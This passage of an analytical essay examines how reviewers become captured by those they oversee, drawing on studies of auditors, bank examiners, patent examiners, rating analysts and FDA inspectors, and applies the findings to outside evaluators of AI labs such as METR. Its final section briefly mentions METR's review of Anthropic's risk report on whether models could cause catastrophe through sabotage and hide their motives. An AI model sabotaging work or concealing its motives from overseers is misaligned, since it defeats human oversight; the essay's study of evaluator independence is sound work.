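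Their finding about tenure is probably more important for clientitis. Supervisors who had been in the job longer did not identify with the industry any more or less than newer ones. This does not fit well with the idea that supervisors gradually absorb the industry's outlook. However, the survey asked about the financial sector as a whole, so it could have missed a growing attachment to one bank. It also compared different people at one time, and those who came to identify most with the industry may already have left to work in it.

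Auditors' feelings about individual clients come closer to clientitis. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the position it preferred, while more experienced auditors and those with a stronger professional identity were less likely to do so. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found the same pattern among 141 auditors at smaller firms in Sweden. In a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden, Neidermeyer (2017) reported that auditors were less objective when their clients had an inspiring style of leadership. Identification with the client explained only part of the effect, so this style may also have an influence of its own.

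These results are also correlations, so the influence could run the other way. An auditor who has already given in to a client several times might come to feel close to that client because the feeling makes those decisions easier to live with, as moral seduction theory would predict.

*The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) reports two experiments with auditors who had no history with the client. Auditors who shared the client's values, and so identified with it more strongly, agreed more with the accounting treatment it wanted. Reminding auditors of their professional identity beforehand removed this difference and made them more sceptical. Because Bauer controlled the reminder, this is evidence of cause, unlike the similar findings in the surveys.

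Bauer's experiments also show that a reviewer can start to identify with a client without years of social contact. This fits the record of Martin McMahon, who became Paraguay's champion within six months. But the auditors made their judgements in an exercise, with no fee or friendship at stake, and the reminder came shortly before the decision, so it is unknown whether it would still work in the third month of a real audit. In an earlier doctoral thesis on the same question, Bauer (2011) reported an inconclusive result for his second experiment.

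Pressure from a host can also backfire. According to Smith School of Business in Canada, researchers found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when the client openly pressured them. But when the pressure was intense enough to threaten their image of themselves as independent professionals, they proposed larger corrections than auditors under weaker pressure. If so, a courteous host has a better chance of winning reviewers over than a bullying one, who may remind them that they are meant to be independent.

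### The New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and keeps teams of examiners on their premises. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not foreseen the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report, which the official inquiry into the crisis later made public, described staff who deferred to the banks, avoided confrontation and weakened their findings to reach consensus. One employee said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Beim advised the Fed to hire people who would speak up, even if some proved disruptive.

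Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011 and lost her job seven months later. During those months she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

In one episode, a deal helped the Spanish bank Santander meet a European capital requirement by parking some of its shares with Goldman for a fee. The senior Fed official stationed at Goldman privately called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to challenge Goldman about it. At the meeting, the examiners raised their main question late and mildly. Afterwards, one of them worried that a harder line would discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals. In another dispute, Segarra had concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed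 her to change the finding, and she lost her job soon after she refused.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra solely because of her performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal judge had already thrown out Segarra's lawsuit in April 2014 on a point of law, without deciding whose account was true. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden, who makes sure a building will not burn down, while Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted supervisors to act like police officers. Dudley's approach to the job was legitimate. The public also cannot see much of a supervisor's toughness, because the law keeps dealings with banks confidential.

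Segarra decided what to record, and journalists chose a small part of it. Beim's report is less open to this objection, because the Fed commissioned it and had no reason to want an unflattering answer, but it relies on what employees said in interviews. It also suggests that a reviewer can pick up the host's outlook from his own colleagues, a cause the surveys didn't look for. Three weeks is hardly long enough to make friends at a bank, but it is long enough to learn from colleagues how examiners are expected to behave. Moving a reviewer to another bank would not help if the team there had the same habits.

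The examiner who feared that Goldman would disclose less depended on the bank for information, which does not require sympathy with it. Kwak told a story that shows identification more plainly. In 2010, people from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company where another agency had examiners based on site. An executive from a different office introduced himself to somebody he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the other agency. This is one secondhand remark, and the examiner may only have meant that he worked in the building. The Conversation described bankers and their supervisors as one "financial class" and said that some cultural capture is almost unavoidable, since supervisors cannot do the job without a close and continuing relationship with bankers.

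### Evaluators who share the labs' worries

According to Kwak, cultural capture is most likely when reviewers resemble the host's staff and share many acquaintances with them, when the host has high status and a social purpose that the reviewers can believe in, and when the questions are technical with no obvious answer. AI evaluation meets all of these conditions to some degree. METR and Redwood Research have their offices in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Many people in these organisations have the same technical training and moved into their work because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

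People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this matters. Some complain that evaluators and lab staff belong to one social circle with similar beliefs, so the evaluators cannot be fully independent. Others reply that few people have the necessary expertise, that former housemates and colleagues often disagree, and that critics should point to particular decisions that friendship has distorted. Acquaintance makes a shared outlook more likely, but it does not prove that any report is wrong. The report on OpenAI's agents by Wijk and colleagues was unflattering to the company.

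The shared fear of AI might protect evaluators from capture, as concern for the environment is supposed to protect the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency. But the labs also say that they exist partly to make AI safe, so an evaluator can take the lab's side out of loyalty to his own cause. He may identify most with the lab's safety researchers, who sometimes disagree with its commercial managers. He may then be hard on the managers but accept the researchers' assumptions without much thought, perhaps including the assumption that the lab should be building the system at all.

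In the surveys and in Bauer's experiments, a reviewer's attachment to his own profession counteracted his attachment to the host. Auditors have a fairly strong professional identity, supported by licences, a code of conduct and generations of predecessors. AI evaluators are also at a disadvantage here, because they have been at work for only a few years and are still deciding what their profession consists of.

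Nobody appears to have measured this among AI evaluators, though it would not be difficult, since Veltrop and de Haan's questions would need little rewording. Evaluators could answer them before moving into a lab and again some months later, and colleagues who test the same models from outside could answer them on the same dates. If the embedded group began to say "we" about the lab and the outside group did not, that would be better evidence of gradual identification than any that exists for bank examiners.

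## How the prospect of a job with the host affects judgement

An evaluator who never comes to identify with a lab may still want to work there. The labs own the most capable models and employ many of the people he trained with. He may be thinking about his next job while he tests a model made by a company that could offer him one.

People often move between overseers and the organisations they oversee, a pattern scholars call the revolving door. Favouring a host in the hope of a job is material capture, even if the host has promised nothing. The reviewer may only be avoiding a quarrel with people he might one day ask for work.

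The same hope could also make a reviewer stricter, because employers want skilled people and a reviewer shows skill by finding what others miss. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) names the two possibilities. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, reviewers who hope for a better job work harder and enforce the rules more aggressively to build and display expertise. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, they ease off to win favour with potential employers. If the first is right, banning reviewers from taking such jobs would remove a reason to review well.

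### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides whether an invention deserves a patent. Inventors usually apply through patent law firms, which often hire former examiners, who know how the office reaches its decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, asked whether examiners had treated their future employers differently from other firms. Their data covered more than a million patent decisions, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), which praised the study.

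Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The difference was largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and smaller in recessions. An examiner's honest opinion of a firm's applications would not obviously change with the job market, but the firm's goodwill is worth more to the examiner when the firm is hiring.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann reported that examiners were lenient towards the firm that eventually hired them and extended much of the same leniency to nearby firms that did not. If an examiner approved more of a firm's applications and later joined it only because he admired its work, he would have no reason to favour its neighbours. But an examiner who hopes to move to a particular city would want to be on good terms with several firms there.

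The test doesn't exclude every innocent explanation, since firms in one city may specialise in the same kind of invention, and an examiner might think well of that whole field. But the patents that examiners granted to likely employers had broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that they were worth less. If examiners had simply been good at recognising strong applications from firms they knew well, those patents should have been at least as good as the others.

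### Credit analysts

Credit analysts at rating agencies grade companies' debts by how likely the borrowers are to repay, and they often leave to work for the companies they rate. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared an analyst's rating of his future employer with another agency's rating of the same company. If the company's finances improve, both agencies should raise their ratings. If only the departing analyst's rating rises, the company's finances are unlikely to be the reason. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, because it measures how the difference between the two agencies' ratings changes over time.

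Analysts who left to work for companies they rated inflated those companies' credit ratings before they switched jobs. Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so they hadn't become more generous in general. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality. If the analysts had been right to rate these companies higher than rival agencies did because they knew them well, their ratings should have told investors more.

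Elisabeth Kempf, a finance scholar, found that the prospect of a job with an investment bank made analysts more accurate when they rated securitised debt, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages. Investment banks put these bonds together and sell them, and they also hire analysts from the rating agencies. Kempf estimated the effect by two methods and reported the results in *The Job Rating Game* (2019), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. When the likelihood of being hired by an underwriting bank rose by one standard deviation (roughly the typical difference between one analyst and another), ratings became 38 to 44 per cent more accurate.

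Kempf found that analysts who later joined a bank were generally more accurate than their colleagues, but not on securities underwritten by the bank that would hire them. The same people therefore appear to have behaved as both hypotheses predict, doing careful work on bonds from other banks and taking less care, or being less candid, with bonds from their future employer.

She concluded that on average the revolving door may strengthen analysts' incentives to be accurate, and warned that restricting these moves without changing how agencies pay their analysts could make ratings worse. That conclusion holds only if the average is what matters. An investor who holds bonds from the bank that is about to hire the analyst gets no benefit from his accuracy in rating other issuers.

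### SEC lawyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the American securities markets. Its trial lawyers often go on to law firms that defend companies against it, and critics have long suspected them of going easy on those firms' clients. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers in 284 civil enforcement actions over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

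SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defended clients against the agency were more aggressive than those who did not. According to Treasury & Risk (2012), which reported an early version of the study, they were more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department and to name chief executives. This fits the human capital hypothesis, because a defence firm wants to hire lawyers who have shown they know how the SEC wins. The result did not hold everywhere, as deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of rent seeking among lawyers based in Washington.

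Critics questioned how much the study could establish. Rachel Hayes, an accounting scholar who discussed it in the same journal (2015), examined how it measured the lawyers' incentives and the SEC's toughness, both of which are hard to observe. The data show where each lawyer went next but not where he hoped to go, so a lawyer who tried for years to join a defence firm and failed would be counted as never having wanted to.

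The sample also includes only cases that the SEC brought, so it would omit any in which a lawyer did a future employer's client the greatest possible favour, by persuading his superiors to drop the matter before filing. A critic from a watchdog group told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency. Seven years after that early version, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still judged the research inconclusive on whether the departures of SEC staff had weakened its enforcement.

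### Bank regulators

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied moves between banks and their regulatory agencies. They collected the CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators from a professional networking site. The economist John Cochrane (2014) noted on his blog that about 10 per cent of the people in the data moved between regulator and industry each year.

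Lucca and colleagues compared states and found that when enforcement was intense, more people moved from banks into regulation and more moved out, although the increase in departures was much smaller. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, one would instead expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was light and they had favours to offer. Lucca and colleagues called their finding evidence for "regulatory schooling", in which strict enforcement makes knowledge of the rules more valuable, so banks hire people who have learned them on the job.

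The study measures flows of people rather than particular decisions, so a few examiners in a state could still have gone easy on banks that later hired them without changing the overall pattern. Regulatory schooling may also have a drawback, because a regulator whose future salary depends on banks needing his expertise has some reason to prefer complicated rules that few other people understand.

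Lucca and colleagues also found that regulators have become harder to keep. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88 per cent of people who started in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, against 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The most educated tended to leave soonest. Some of the decline may come from the use of CVs as a source, since people who started in 1988 may have left out short early jobs when they wrote their CVs twenty years later. But if the trend is real, an agency that banned moves to the banks might lose its best applicants.

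### When each prediction holds

These studies disagree less than they first appear to, because the future employers had different interests in the reviewer's decisions.

A reviewer has most reason to be lenient when he is judging an employer he hopes to join. A company gains directly from a higher credit rating, and a patent law firm gains when its client's application succeeds. A defence firm differs because the SEC prosecutes its clients, not the firm, and more aggressive prosecution brings it business. Kempf's results are the best support for this explanation because she compared the same people's work on different securities. Comparisons between patent examiners and SEC lawyers are weaker evidence, since the two jobs differ in many other ways.

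The effect of a prospective job also depends on whether other employers can see good work. An SEC lawyer wins or loses cases in public, and anyone can check a credit rating against whether the borrower later defaults. A patent examiner who correctly rejects a bad application gains no reputation for it outside the office, but the law firm that filed the application will remember the rejection.

Lastly, strictness helps a reviewer's job prospects more when there are many possible employers. An analyst who offends one bank can still impress several others, but a reviewer whose skills are useful to only a handful of companies has fewer alternatives.

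AI evaluators resemble the credit analysts in Cornaggia and colleagues' study in that they report on the labs that might hire them. Their judgement is also at risk because only a few companies build the most capable models, and the other companies may never see the evidence in an embedded evaluator's report.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its own research, and kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. Anthropic can therefore judge the quality of an individual evaluator's work much better than its competitors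 can.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault. Publishing the evidence would show his skill and make each of four rival labs two percentage points more likely to offer him a job, but it would make the host five points less likely to do so. Across the five labs he gains eight points and loses five, so he has an incentive to be strict. If the host redacts the evidence and the rivals can no longer judge his work, he loses five points and gains nothing. The redaction reverses his incentive even though the host's attitude to him stays the same.

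The numbers are invented, and a lab might react differently. The people who run its safety research need testers who find faults, and they might be impressed by an outsider who found one that their own staff had missed. A manager preparing a product launch might be less grateful. An evaluator who wants a job at the lab could therefore become stricter or more lenient depending on which of them does the hiring, but nobody seems to have studied this. The method that Cornaggia and colleagues used could test it, since several outside organisations often test the same model. It would require a record of which evaluators later joined which lab, and enough such moves to compare.

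### What the evaluators' rules ask about employment

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce, one of its members, founded and chairs. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist on which evaluators report whether anyone working on the evaluation also works, at the same time, for the company that made the system or for one of its direct competitors.

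The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the Forum in two essays. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how staff and money move among AI companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of one evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. People involved in the project then pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and his second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what he considers its loopholes.

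His main complaint about the employment question is that it covers only the present. An evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract with it last week, or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals also consider past interests. *PNAS*, for instance, treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before submission.

He gives three examples:

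| Evaluator | Connection with the company, according to Bak-Coleman | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A member of METR's team | In talks with Anthropic about a job | METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Luke Hewitt | Had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion; listed as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o | Transluce's report on AI behaviour and mental health, which covered GPT-4o |
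| Tom Cunningham | Had left OpenAI to join METR | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026, which covered OpenAI |

Only the first example is about the prospect of a job. According to Bak-Coleman, METR answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic. The link he gives for the job talks leads to the disclosures in METR's report, so METR appears to have told its readers about them. The example is therefore strong evidence against the checklist, but it only weakly suggests that METR was hiding anything.

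Hewitt's case is closer to what Moore and colleagues described, in which a reviewer has to judge something he had a part in. He had contributed to OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, and the later report examined the same model, though on a different subject. Cunningham used to work at OpenAI. METR lists him among its technical staff, and Bak-Coleman says that METR's AEF-1 checklist for the report did not mention his time at OpenAI. A former employee may be loyal to his old colleagues, or may have left because he disagreed with them, so it is hard to guess which way he would lean, and readers could allow for a bias only if they knew he had worked there.

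AEF-1 is somewhat stricter than its employment question suggests, because it also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the host would surely count as one, but Bak-Coleman's point is that no specific item on the checklist would catch it, so an evaluator who only answers the questions could leave it out. Since a checklist is meant to avoid relying on people's conscientiousness, his criticism seems fair. Adding questions about recent work, consulting and any talks about a job would easily address it.

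His critique also covers ownership, family ties, donors and a company's power to refuse future access. He points out that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. He acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

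AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is broader in that it would forbid evaluation organisations to accept payment "or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". A job offered in return for a favourable report would break that rule. But the studies of patent examiners and analysts suggest that reviewers can be lenient without such an offer, and an employer who likes a reviewer's work doesn't have to say which findings he liked. The letter also asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts, which would cover an ordinary job offer if evaluators interpret it that way.

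Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's, says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. If an evaluator with no shares in the company and no salary from it hopes to be hired there, his future income may depend on the company more than a small shareholder's does.

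### METR's policy and its report on Anthropic

METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It takes no funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading labs. Its written policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, tells staff to write down the full details of any conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published everything they wrote down.

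This test is better than AEF-1's question about employment because it has no time limit and depends partly on what the person did. Someone in job talks who only checked the graphs would raise less concern than someone who drafted the conclusions. The weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine how a reasonable outsider would react. Because they know and trust their colleague, they may underestimate an outsider's concern.

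Bak-Coleman thinks that the whole network of evaluators fails this test, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is a useful check on our intuitions, but an oil company's former engineers are also among the few people who know where its pipes are likely to leak. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at a lab would protect the evaluators' reputation but make them somewhat less competent.

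METR's assessment of Anthropic shows no clear sign of favour. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower AI development, but it may have pleased investors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later the same month. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

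METR's companion report is easier to interpret. Anthropic judged the danger from automated research to be low in its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A team eager to please Anthropic would probably not have published that.

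But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine them. An evaluator who wants a job has the most room to be generous in such cases, because he can choose the kinder of two reasonable readings without saying anything false. Readers cannot check his choice, because Anthropic removed the evidence they would need.

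## Do reviewers find less the longer they stay?

Leniency that no reader could detect in one report may show up across thousands. Researchers can compare what reviewers reported on a first visit with what they reported once they knew the host. If friendship, dependence on access and the hope of a job all build up over time, findings should become milder.

Comparing a reviewer's early findings with later ones is misleading, because hosts change too. If an inspector criticises a factory's fire doors in March and the factory repairs them by September, the inspector will find less wrong without having become more lenient. A useful study has to distinguish growing leniency from real improvement by the host.

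### Factory auditors who return

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often have auditors check how those factories treat their workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the largest auditing companies, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70 per cent of the audits took place in China. The auditors checked for a common list of violations, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked emergency exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit. In 15 per cent of the audits, at least one member of the team had audited the same factory earlier in the period.

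Correlations published by Short and colleagues imply that, in the raw data, teams with a returning member reported about two fewer violations than other teams. But compared with a factory's first audit, auditors typically found nearly one fewer violation at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth, whether or not they had been there before. Returning auditors appear only at later audits, so they would report fewer violations even if they were as strict as new auditors.

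Short and colleagues dealt with this by using a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

log(expected violations) = factory's own level + effect of audit number + other factors − 0.043 if an auditor has returned

The first term makes the model compare each factory with itself, so a good factory that often sees the same auditor does not distort the result. The second allows for the improvement factories usually make from one audit to the next. The other factors include the year, the size of the team and whether the visit was a follow-up. The remaining −0.043 means that a team with a returning auditor reports about 4 per cent fewer violations than a team of strangers, or 6.2 instead of 6.5. This difference is about a seventh of the raw gap.

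The model cannot control for a factory improving unusually fast just when a familiar auditor came back. This would matter only if the auditing company tended to send familiar auditors to factories that were improving fast. Its managers told the researchers that they assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so this pattern is unlikely but possible.

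The estimate for returning auditors is the least robust of Short and colleagues' results, which they considered quite robust because the estimates changed little when they left out various kinds of audit. In two of the four checks, it shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. One of these checks included only teams of at least two people, and the other left out each factory's first audit. Leaving out first audits arguably gives the fairest comparison, since every remaining audit could have included a returning auditor. The result of that check is compatible with anything from about 7 per cent fewer violations to 2 per cent more. However, the data do not show visits before 2004, so some auditors whom the study counted as strangers probably knew the factory already, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

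It is also unclear whether fewer violations mean a worse audit. Short and colleagues cite a classic study of government inspectors that described newcomers as citing every breach because they did not know which ones were dangerous. An auditor who knows the factory might sensibly ignore a trivial breach. Short and colleagues suspected instead that returning auditors look where they looked last time and gradually adopt the management's point of view, but their data could not show which explanation was right. Leniency can be dangerous. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified it.

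Short and colleagues also found that auditors' time in the job had the opposite effect. Other things being equal, a team whose longest-serving member had two years' experience at the auditing company would report about 6.1 violations, and one with six years' experience about 6.7. Auditing experience therefore added more findings than familiarity with one factory took away, so a company that replaces a returning veteran with a novice could easily get a less thorough audit. Most of the auditing managers the researchers interviewed were unconcerned about sending people back to the same site, and several said it made the audit quicker and cheaper.

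Who paid for the audit also mattered more than whether the auditor had been there before. Auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, twice the estimated effect of a returning auditor.

### Investigators who return to medical-device plants

An auditor decides which violations to record, so the number he records is a poor measure of his leniency. Problems that emerge after the visit are a better measure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants that make medical devices, and a company that has sold faulty devices may later have to recall them. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers seven years of inspections and recalls. The data included 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector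 rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

An FDA inspection ends in one of three ways: no action, voluntary action by the plant or official action by the FDA. Ball and colleagues estimated the hazard of a recall, which is the rate at which recalls occur among plants still awaiting their next one. Inspection results predicted this hazard well when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable with repeat visits. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the hazard was 21 per cent higher after the second and 57 per cent higher after the third. The figure for third visits is less certain because the data contain only 171 of them, against 1,285 second visits.

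Improvement at the plants cannot explain this result, since it should lead to fewer recalls. But the FDA may send the same investigator back to troubled plants, which would have had more recalls anyway. Ball and colleagues test for this in several ways in their online appendix. Their estimates controlled for a plant's recalls in the previous three years and for the number and riskiness of its products. Plants that had done badly at the previous inspection were no more likely to get a familiar investigator at the next. The pattern also held for routine inspections alone, which exclude follow-up visits to plants with known problems. It held when they compared inspections by the same investigator, so it does not come from a few weak investigators who happened to return often.

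These tests cannot replace random assignment, and the 21 and 57 per cent figures come from an analysis that Ball and colleagues added after their main one. Still, the FDA evidence is stronger than the evidence on factories, because the effect is larger and the investigator does not record the outcome.

The appendix also shows that the number of times an investigator had been to a plant made no detectable difference to the chance that his inspection would end in official action, so counting severe verdicts would not have revealed a problem. But the verdicts became less informative about the risk of a recall. A clean inspection normally went with a lower hazard of recall than one that ended in official action, and this difference shrank each time the same investigator came back.

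The problem seems to come from consecutive visits by the same investigator. In about three quarters of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the previous inspection, and the hazard rose with experience gained this way. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, an investigator's earlier experience of it was associated with a lower hazard. So knowing the plant may help if someone else has inspected it in the meantime. But only 423 repeat visits followed an inspection by someone else, and the FDA did not choose them at random.

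Recalls are also an imperfect measure. Companies begin most recalls themselves, and an investigator whom the managers trust might persuade them to withdraw devices they would otherwise have left in hospitals. More recalls would then be a good sign. Ball and colleagues favoured a different explanation, and Enno Siemsen, one of the three, suggested in the press release that a plant may relax its standards once it knows the investigator. The weaker verdicts support him somewhat, because an investigator who can persuade a company to recall its products should also be able to tell good plants from bad ones.

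INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would cut recalls by about 100 a year, or 20 per cent, for an extra $800,000 in travel costs. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes all the added risk and that a new investigator would otherwise inspect the plant equally well.

### Financial auditors do badly at first

Studies of company accounts suggest that a newly appointed auditor is a risk too. Most of these studies judge an audit by the accounts the auditor approved. A company's profit is the cash it received minus the cash it paid out, plus accruals, which are adjustments for things such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Accruals depend on estimates, so managers can use them to make profits look better or smoother than they are. Researchers predict a normal level of accruals from a company's sales and assets, and treat a large difference from that level as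 a sign of poor accounts.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the biggest American audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies in their second or third year with an auditor had lower-quality accounts than those in their fourth to eighth year, and quality showed no sign of falling after nine years or more. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, found that accruals were less extreme, in both directions, where the auditor had served longer. They took this to mean that auditors restrain managers more firmly over time.

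Both studies measured how long the audit firm had kept the client. A firm can keep a client for thirty years while the partner who leads the audit changes several times, and American professional rules already required such changes at the time. Clientitis affects individuals, so the partner's tenure is the closer comparison.

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, could study individual partners because Australian audit reports named them. They used accounts from 1995, before Australia limited how long a partner could stay. Partners who had served a financially distressed company for more than seven years were less likely to warn shareholders that it might not survive. Companies with long-serving partners also showed some tendency to just reach their profit targets. But Carey and Simnett found no link between a partner's tenure and abnormal accruals.

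### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies counted different things as findings. A warning that a company may fail is the auditor's own decision, and the client will resent it. Accruals depend on the company's business and its managers' choices as well as the auditor's corrections, so an auditor's leniency is harder to see in them. Carey and Simnett found deterioration in the warnings, the measure closest to the auditor's judgement, but none in the accruals. In the FDA study, by contrast, the verdicts looked normal and only later recalls exposed the problem. A researcher with just one measure could therefore miss a real effect in either setting.

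Who chooses the reviewer also matters. The FDA assigns its own investigators, and the auditing company in Short and colleagues' study decided whom to send. By contrast, companies hire their financial auditors and can dismiss them, and audit firms can drop clients they distrust. Long financial audit relationships are therefore those both sides wanted to continue, and the worst cases tend to end before they become long.

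Suppose that 20 of an audit firm's 100 new clients have dubious accounts, and that each year the firm loses a quarter of its remaining dubious clients and 5 per cent of its remaining sound ones. After eight years, about 2 dubious clients and 53 sound ones would remain. The share of dubious accounts would have fallen from 20 per cent to under 4 per cent, although no auditor had learned anything or become stricter. The clients that left would become other firms' new clients and make short relationships look worse. Johnson and colleagues matched companies by industry and size, which does not remove this kind of sorting. For the same reason, their results and those of Myers and colleagues provide little evidence about what would happen if the law forced companies to change audit firms.

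The third difference is how long reviewers take to become competent. A factory auditor with a list of questions about fire exits and wage slips can do useful work on his first day. The auditor of a multinational company has to understand its subsidiaries, contracts and computer systems, and until he does he depends on the client's staff to explain them. Kwak and the psychologists who proposed moral seduction described pressures that might affect both auditors, but only the multinational's auditor has much to gain from a few more years with the client.

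Another invented example shows how these effects combine. In his first year, an auditor misses 30 of every 100 faults because he does not know the company. Learning halves the number he misses for that reason each year, but familiarity makes him overlook 2 faults in the second year, 4 in the third and so on. In total he misses 30 faults in the first year, 17 in the second, about 10 in the fourth and more than 14 in the eighth. A factory auditor learns and grows familiar at the same rates, but his ignorance of the site makes him miss only 4 faults at the start. He misses 4 on each of his first two yearly visits and 5 on the third. Familiarity harms both auditors' work equally, but a study that compared early years with later ones would find that the company auditor improved and the factory auditor declined.

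Staying too long may do some harm to an individual's judgement. The harm would show early in simple work, but in complicated work the gains from learning could hide it for years. This would reconcile the studies, though none of them tested it. An audit firm's files and remaining staff can also preserve much of what a departing partner knew, which may explain why long service by a firm looks safer than long service by a partner.

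### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of AI labs are too few for this kind of analysis, but METR has judged Anthropic's claims more than once, and its judgements have become more critical.

| Date | Question | METR on Anthropic's case | METR on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Could Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 cause a catastrophe through sabotage? | Mostly clear and adequate | Low |
| May 2026 | Could Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models cause one by automating research? | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Very low, on other evidence |
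| November 2026 | How much faster had Anthropic's progress become? | Public risk report understated the acceleration | Low for the models of mid-July |

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, an internal critique and written answers to METR's questions. METR's reviewers thought the company was too confident in places, for example about how easily a model could hide its motives, but they agreed with the conclusion and judged the small redactions reasonable. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information before publication but changed nothing.

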